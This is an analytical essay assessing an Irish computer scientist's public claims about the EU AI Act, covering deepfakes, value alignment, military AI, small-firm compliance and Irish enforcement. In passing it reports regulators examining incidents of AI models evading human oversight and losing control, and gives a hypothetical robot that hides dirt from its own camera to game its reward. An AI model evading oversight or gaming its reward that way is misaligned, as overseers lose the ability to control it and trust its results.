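A company's response to a binding rule proposed by a legislature is a better test of its sincerity. On 27 November 2023, associations representing European and international technology companies objected to the direction of the EU's proposals for general-purpose AI, in LexisNexis' *Joint industry statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). Companies can oppose one draft without opposing regulation, but the objection supports O'Sullivan's suspicion somewhat better than the missing off switch does. His own testimony points the other way, because later in the February 2024 hearing he recalled from his time on the expert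 group that many technology companies "really want regulation" and would like politicians to tell them where the line is. He apparently doubted that the companies feared AI, but not that they wanted rules.

His claim about distraction has held up less well. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the Act held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models. Many people who worry about extinction think loss of control could cause it, and the Act's regulators now treat loss of control as part of their ordinary work.

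O'Sullivan could reply that the rules for recruitment software and other high-risk systems have been delayed while those for general-purpose models have gone ahead. But the preamble to the 2026 amendments attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities, and neither has much to do with talk of extinction.

He was also sceptical because he thought the technology was weak. He told Fox that most AI systems "are not as smart as your pet dog", and told Walsh that chatbots "can't really do mathematics". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). His comparison with a dog covered only "most AI systems" and still holds for simple ones such as spam filters, but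 it is no longer useful to legislators considering the models in Articles 51 to 55.

He was more measured in writing than in interviews. The RTÉ article accepts that both short-term and long-term risks need attention and argues that climate change is the more immediate threat to humanity.

### Deepfakes and traceability

O'Sullivan's most direct criticism of the Act in February 2024 concerned deepfakes. He told the committee that the Act requires labels, but "that does not address the generation issue". He said people who make abusive images "are already criminals" and would not label anything. Kris Shrishak, another witness, agreed that the law mostly targeted circulation and doubted whether anyone could reliably detect a deepfake without a label.

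A deputy, Seán Sherlock, asked who should be responsible for AI-generated images of child abuse. O'Sullivan answered "everybody who is involved in the chain", from the developer of the tool to whoever shows the image to viewers. He wanted information to be as traceable as food. Images have no equivalent of EU food law, which requires each business to be able to name the supplier it bought from and the business it sold to, so that inspectors can trace a bad batch to its source.

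Article 50 goes further than O'Sullivan suggested, though not nearly as far as he wanted. It requires the person who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. It also requires the software's provider to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. A blackmailer who uses an ordinary commercial image generator should therefore get an image that is already marked, but may be able to remove the mark or may use a modified tool that never adds one. Even an intact mark need only show that a machine made the image, not who asked for it.

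His point about criminals is stronger than he made it, because the duty to disclose doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. He gave the committee the example of sitting at home and making a deepfake to influence an election or hurt someone in a school. If he did that as a private individual, Article 50 would not require him to label the deepfake, although other laws might punish him for making it.

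The 2026 amendments partly address his complaint about generation by adding to Article 5's prohibited practices a ban aimed at AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The preamble mentions "nudification" apps, which O'Sullivan had described to the committee as among the most worrying uses of AI. The ban moves some responsibility to the makers of these tools, as he had asked. It will have most effect on companies that sell openly in the EU and least on someone who adapts a free image model at home. Non-sexual election deepfakes still fall only under the labelling rules.

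O'Sullivan also asked what the crime is if the child in an abusive image never existed, a question he left to lawyers. Irish law already addressed this, since the Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998 covers computer-generated figures that resemble a child. One reason for such a rule, given in the preamble to the 2026 amendments, is that even wholly synthetic images risk "normalising" sexual violence against children. This reasoning is close to O'Sullivan's suggestion that making harmful content should be a crime against society, even when there is no identifiable victim.

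### What he means by value alignment

At the same hearing O'Sullivan said several times that social media had a "value alignment problem". Platforms make money by holding people's attention, and the content that holds attention best is often bad for the people who see it. He wanted companies to show that their algorithms and business models were aligned with "the well-being of society".

AI researchers usually use the term "alignment" differently, for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. A cleaning robot is misaligned in this sense if its designers reward it for seeing no dirt and it learns to hide dirt from its own camera. A recommender system that keeps a teenager watching until 2 a.m. may be doing exactly what the company built it to do. Better engineering could fix the robot, but it would only make the recommender more effective at keeping the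 teenager watching. The problem O'Sullivan describes therefore calls for regulation or a different business model. He has no known remarks on the Act and alignment in the technical sense.

O'Sullivan told the committee that, as far as he was aware, no regulatory structure in the world held companies accountable for value alignment. The EU's Digital Services Act, which he had mentioned earlier in the hearing, already did so to a considerable extent. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, children, and physical and mental well-being. They must also examine how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, if necessary by changing their algorithms. It also lists prominent labels on deepfakes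 as a possible measure, which covers the platform that shows the content, the last link in his chain of accountability.

These duties had applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Six days after O'Sullivan testified, the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok that covered addictive design and the "rabbit holes" its recommendations might lead users into.

A narrower version of his claim is still correct, because the Digital Services Act doesn't define society's values or forbid a company to make its money from attention. Under the Act, platforms assess their own risks first, and outside auditors and the Commission check afterwards. Articles 34 and 35 don't apply to smaller platforms at all. O'Sullivan admitted that the values would have to be defined before anyone could be penalised for violating them, and he left that work to others.

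### Military and national security uses

The Act's omission of military AI, which he mentioned in April 2026, is deliberate. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A language model on public sale is therefore still covered if an army also buys it, although the army's own use may well be exempt. The exemption also depends on the purpose rather than the organisation, which could matter in Ireland, where the Garda Síochána is both the police force and the state's main security service.

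O'Sullivan's concern about autonomous weapons seems to have grown. In February 2024 he said he did not think lethal autonomous weapons would ever exist, because the world's militaries were so cautious about them. In April 2026, according to VideoParliament's *Alice-Mary Higgins* (2026), he warned that anyone with a laptop and an internet connection could start building AI systems that are effectively weapons. By contrast, the older weapons that states have tried to control are expensive and hard to acquire.

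In VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy* (2026), the deputy Paul Murphy asks O'Sullivan about reports that Israel had used AI to select some 38,000 people in Gaza as targets after finding the software 90% accurate. O'Sullivan replies that this was not responsible use, and that AI should never make decisions about people's lives. At 90% accuracy, about 3,800 of the 38,000 would be mistakes. He adds that even 99% would not be adequate.

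O'Sullivan wanted a treaty or some other global law, but he doubted that the United Nations could deliver one because the most powerful states don't cooperate enough. The Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'* reported that another witness was due to tell the committee that a treaty was needed urgently. When Senator Alice-Mary Higgins suggested that Ireland could pass its own law on autonomous weapons, since the AI Act leaves states free to do so, O'Sullivan welcomed the idea. Such a law would bind only Ireland, but he thought it should be written so that other countries could copy its mechanisms without signing up to it.

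## Innovation, small firms and enforcement

In February 2024 O'Sullivan warned the Oireachtas committee on children that regulation could leave Europe dependent on other countries' AI. He also complained there that Europe doesn't enforce its existing rules. The two concerns are compatible, since a small firm may spend months working out what a law requires while a competitor ignores it without penalty.

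### Europe as an importer of AI

O'Sullivan's warning was brief, and he presented it as a concern "in Europe" rather than his own finding. According to the Oireachtas transcript, he said that Europe is "fantastic at regulation" and produces some of the leading people in AI, but that they work in China and the United States. He called Europe "essentially an importer" of the technology and said regulation might leave it using imported and "in some sense secondary" products.

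O'Sullivan said Europe is good at writing digital laws, but in his next answer he told the committee that "we do not do a good job on enforcement".

He gave no figures for the researchers who leave. Examples are easy to find, but regulation doesn't explain all of them. Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, finished his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and was at Bell Labs in New Jersey a year later, when Europe had no AI law. Moves to China don't fit the argument well, because China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 it has imposed content rules on companies that offer generative AI to the public, and many of them also have to carry out a security assessment.

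In Ireland the more immediate problem was research funding. In a 2024 submission to the Department of Enterprise, the Insight research centre predicted that very few people would start a PhD in AI over the next two years. One training programme had stopped enrolling students in 2023, and the main research centres' grants would run out before a new student could finish. O'Sullivan is one of the submission's 11 named contributors.

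The claim about imports is mostly right for large language models. The same submission lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and X, all American, as makers of models large enough to come under the Act's strictest model rules. France's Mistral is an exception. DeepMind might have been another, but Google bought the London company in 2014, four years before the GDPR applied, so regulation can't have caused that sale. The AI Act also can't have caused the dependence O'Sullivan described in February 2024, since none of its duties applied until a year later.

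But his fear was about the future, and there he has a better case. He didn't explain "secondary", but it could mean that Europeans get products later than everyone else. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023, but EU users had to wait until July while Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised questions about privacy. That delay was short, and it came from a regulator doing what O'Sullivan wanted regulators to do more often.

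Most of the evidence that the AI Act itself holds Europe back comes from companies' own accounts. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk AI even when they lost business as a result. Others reported slower development, nervous customers and sceptical investors.

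In one interview, Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklift trucks, described almost exactly what O'Sullivan feared. The company said that big software suppliers such as Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously, but that it still saw "major deficits" among smaller ones. A European buyer worried about the Act may therefore choose an American supplier.

The study can't show how common this is. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks, so the sample may over-represent companies with complaints. The interviews also took place in September and October 2025, before any high-risk duties applied, so companies were mostly describing what they expected. Michael Kolain, of the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, made the same point to the researchers about claims that the EU would stifle innovation,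 and asked "what kind of innovation, and for whom?"

The Act places the same duties on an American company that sells recruitment software in the EU as on an Irish one. The American company is more likely to have a legal department, though, so the Act's costs burden small firms most, wherever they are. O'Sullivan's argument would be stronger if it were about firm size rather than about Europe.

### Companies that want to know where the line is

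O'Sullivan told the committee that the first thing to surprise him on the expert group was how many technology companies wanted regulation. He said they were afraid of crossing a line they would learn about only when the public complained. They preferred politicians to draw the line, so that the companies could "stand up against it" and the politicians would be responsible for where it was.

His doubts about the AI companies that went to Congress don't contradict this, since he questioned their fear of AI, not their wish for rules. But he also found their request regrettable, which fits less well. If companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want a clear law, legislators can use that wish without believing what the companies say about danger.

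The interviews by Hacker and colleagues support his account of what companies want, although most of the companies interviewed are European and much smaller than the ones that went to Congress. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Empion, a German human resources firm, asked for a 20-page brochure of guidance.

The companies seem not to have got what O'Sullivan says they hoped for on responsibility. Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL, a German translation company, described the high-risk rules as "legislators shifting responsibility onto developers". He has a point, since politicians have left the hardest question, which risks are "acceptable", to the provider.

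### The company on the industrial estate

By April 2026 O'Sullivan thought the Act had left companies with "a lot of uncertainty about what it actually really means". In the VideoParliament transcript he asks the Oireachtas committee on AI to imagine a company "in your local industrial estate" building an AI system, and wonders what that company should be doing today.

The answer is easy for most such companies. For example, a firm whose software predicts how many loaves a bakery will sell has almost no duties under the Act. It is harder for a firm with, say, eight employees and annual sales of €1 million that makes a tool to read CVs and rank the applicants.

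The tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The firm could avoid the high-risk requirements if its software performed only a narrow procedural task, such as converting every CV to the same format. But ranking people by their likely performance counts as profiling, which rules out this exemption. The Act would also ban a feature that judged candidates' emotions in video interviews, since the Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition at work as covering recruitment.

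Before it sells the tool, the firm has to do roughly the following:

- identify how the tool could harm applicants, and reduce those risks
- check the training data for bias, since a tool trained on past hiring decisions may learn to prefer men
- write technical documentation and instructions for employers
- build in automatic logs and a way for a recruiter to overrule the ranking
- test the tool's accuracy and security
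- set up a quality management system

It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents.

Some of this is hard even for a firm that wants to comply. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants from ethnic minorities, the firm needs to know which applicants belong to one, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that the lack of guidance on following both the GDPR and the AI Act's rules on testing for bias created a "compliance dilemma".

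The Act lets small firms submit simplified technical documentation, on a form the Commission has to provide. Those with fewer than ten employees can also simplify parts of their quality management system. Small firms get free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test their products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. A firm that follows the regulator's guidance there in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, though it still has to pay for any damage it causes.

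Small firms also face much lower maximum fines. For breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm the limit is whichever is lower, so the CV firm risks at most €30,000. Read literally, the rule means that a start-up with no turnover in the previous year can't be fined. The regulator could still order it to take the product off the market, which is probably the greater threat for a firm with one product.

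Of these measures, only the sandbox does much to reduce the uncertainty O'Sullivan complained about. A lower fine doesn't make it clearer how to comply. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor who sits with O'Sullivan on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, argued for a sandbox before the Oireachtas in June 2025. It would let start-ups get advice on complying with the Act and on risks such as algorithmic bias, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Deirdre Ahern appearance at Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025).

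Empion is the closest to O'Sullivan's example among the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion had always regarded documentation as part of good engineering. But she also called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies, because nobody there has time to read about a thousand pages. The Act itself is 144 pages long, so her estimate must either include guidance and related documents or be an exaggeration. Either way, her two remarks together suggest that a competent small firm can meet the requirements once it knows what they are.

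Customers may not wait for the firm to find out. Tiplu, a German medical software company, told the researchers about tenders that required a product to meet all current and future legal requirements that might apply. A small supplier can hardly promise that, but it may lose the contract if it doesn't.

When O'Sullivan asked his question, even the deadline was uncertain. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late and the EU was negotiating a postponement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission had proposed in November 2025. He described the omnibus to the committee as "fine tuning", but it was a bigger change for the firm on the industrial estate, whose deadline for the CV tool moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

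O'Sullivan is not known to have said anything about small firms and the Act before the EU adopted it. In 2021 he expected the law to protect businesses in general, and at the February 2024 hearing he didn't mention small ones. The Insight submission does discuss them, and calls for low compliance costs, early sandboxes and a regulator that advises start-ups. But the Department of Enterprise opened its consultation on 21 May 2024, the day of the Act's formal adoption, so the submission came too late to be a comment on the draft.

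The submission is in the centre's name and does not identify who wrote which passage. It is fair to say that O'Sullivan put his name to its recommendations, but not to quote its sentences as his.

### Enforcement and the proposed charter

O'Sullivan told the committee in February 2024 that Europe already had the laws it needed, listing the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but lacked enforcement. Since the AI Act was not yet in force, he was criticising enforcement of the older laws and predicting the same problem for the new one.

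His example was Ireland's digital age of consent. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's permission if the child is below a certain age, which each country sets between 13 and 16. O'Sullivan had argued for 16 to the same committee in 2018, and Ireland chose that age. Six years later, he said, the country still didn't enforce the rule enough. He compared the platforms to a nightclub that lets in anyone who claims to be 18.

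Alex Cooney, chief executive of the Irish charity CyberSafeKids, told the hearing that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 in its surveys had their own accounts on apps such as YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, although all of them were below the minimum age. This figure measures breaches of the companies' own age limits rather than of the GDPR. But a company that believes a nine-year-old is an adult won't ask a parent for consent, so the figure supports O'Sullivan's example fairly well.

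He also objected that Irish online safety law expects people who have been harmed to "form an orderly line", while a platform can harm millions of people at once. The AI Act partly meets this objection. It lets individuals complain, and it also allows approved consumer organisations to bring one action on behalf of many people.

O'Sullivan proposed an international charter or code of conduct. He didn't expect a treaty or a law, so he suggested that Ireland pick a few topics on which countries could agree, such as online trolling, and ask companies to sign up. He thought "good old-fashioned shame and peer pressure" would get them to cooperate, because they were now very sensitive to both.

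He had undermined this a minute earlier by telling the committee that a 15-year-old could build an AI system to deal with trolls, and that platforms hadn't done so because there was "no willingness". If social media companies could stop trolling that easily but haven't, despite many years of embarrassment over it, a charter is unlikely to make them do so.

In an opening statement, before O'Sullivan mentioned a charter, Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had argued against relying on voluntary action. Ryan said that technology companies had a "remarkably poor record of self-improvement", even when they knew that lives were at risk, and cited Facebook's part in the 2017 genocide in Myanmar. Ryan wanted a regulator willing to investigate and "take a scalp" under existing laws.

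Ryan also told the committee about working in the industry as the GDPR approached. Colleagues in Silicon Valley asked whether the Europeans were serious, because the law as written would change how they made money. Ryan said yes, but later thought that answer naive. The story suggests that companies respond to a rule while they expect it to be enforced, and stop when they learn it won't be.

O'Sullivan's charter could still be useful where no law exists, and he proposed it partly because countries disagree about basic values. It would probably add little inside the EU, since Meta refused to sign even the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is backed by the Act.

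Kris Shrishak, Ryan's colleague at the ICCL, was more interested in who would enforce the rules. Shrishak told the committee that Ireland had a chance to set up a "fantastic" AI regulator and could set the tone for the rest of the EU by recruiting good technical and legal people early. This answers O'Sullivan's complaint more practically than the charter does, since a regulator needs staff who understand a company's software to question the company's account of it.

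In *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* in July 2024, Shrishak argued that regulators should have an "investigative and sceptical" culture and that the staff who help companies in a sandbox should be separate from those who enforce the law. Shrishak proposed giving the central role to a body such as the Data Protection Commission, but also criticised Ireland's "lethargic" enforcement of the GDPR, which is that commission's job. At the February hearing, Shrishak had expressed hope that the two new data protection commissioners the government named that afternoon would change things.

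The Insight submission instead asked for a new agency, arguing that an already busy commission would treat AI as secondary. It also predicted that the makers of the largest language models, which have their European headquarters in Ireland, would keep the Irish regulator busy. That part of the argument is weak, because the European Commission enforces the rules for those models. Irish authorities mostly deal with products like the CV tool.

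### Ireland's AI Office and the new deadlines

Ireland divided enforcement of the Act among several bodies. The minister for enterprise issued regulations designating national authorities on 25 July 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* (2025), about a week before the Act's deadline. A year later there were 15 authorities, according to an Irish Times editorial (2026) on the country's "distributed" model.

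In the summer of 2026 the government introduced a bill that completes the arrangement, and the minister of state Niamh Smyth called it essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation, according to Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). The president has since signed it, as announced in the President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reports that in August the government appointed a chairwoman and board for the AI Office, which will co-ordinate the authorities.

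This is close to what Insight had asked for, a new central body that works with existing regulators. It suits medical device companies, which can deal with a regulator they already know. But it makes Shrishak's concern about staffing more serious, because 15 authorities now need to have people who can examine an AI system, or at least borrow them from the AI Office.

The main dispute has been about independence. In May 2026 the human rights commission (IHREC) told an Oireachtas committee that the outline of the law risked creating oversight that was not independent enough (*Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026). The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially.

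Ireland has a particular reason to worry about this, because its government appoints the AI Office's board while courting the companies the office oversees. At the February 2024 hearing, the deputy Seán Sherlock wondered whether successive governments had gone easy on technology companies because of the jobs they bring, and the government will face the same suspicion over the office. But IHREC was criticising an outline, and the office has barely begun work, so its first difficult cases will be better evidence. O'Sullivan has made no known comment on the dispute.

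The Digital Omnibus gives the Irish authorities more time to prepare. These are the main dates after the 2026 amendments:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

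The delay addresses a real complaint about the technical standards. One small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that the standards would probably arrive in the same month as the original deadline, too late to be useful. SAP said its teams would keep working during a postponement.

Jürgen Bering, of the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, opposed any delay. He expected understaffed regulators to be lenient at first anyway, and pointed out that a formal postponement would also protect companies that broke the rules deliberately. A firm that knowingly sells recruiters a biased CV tool before December 2027, for example, won't break the Act's high-risk rules, and most of those rules won't apply to the tool afterwards unless the firm significantly changes its design. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely on the GDPR and equality law, and Ireland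 would have to enforce those laws better than O'Sullivan thought it did in 2024.
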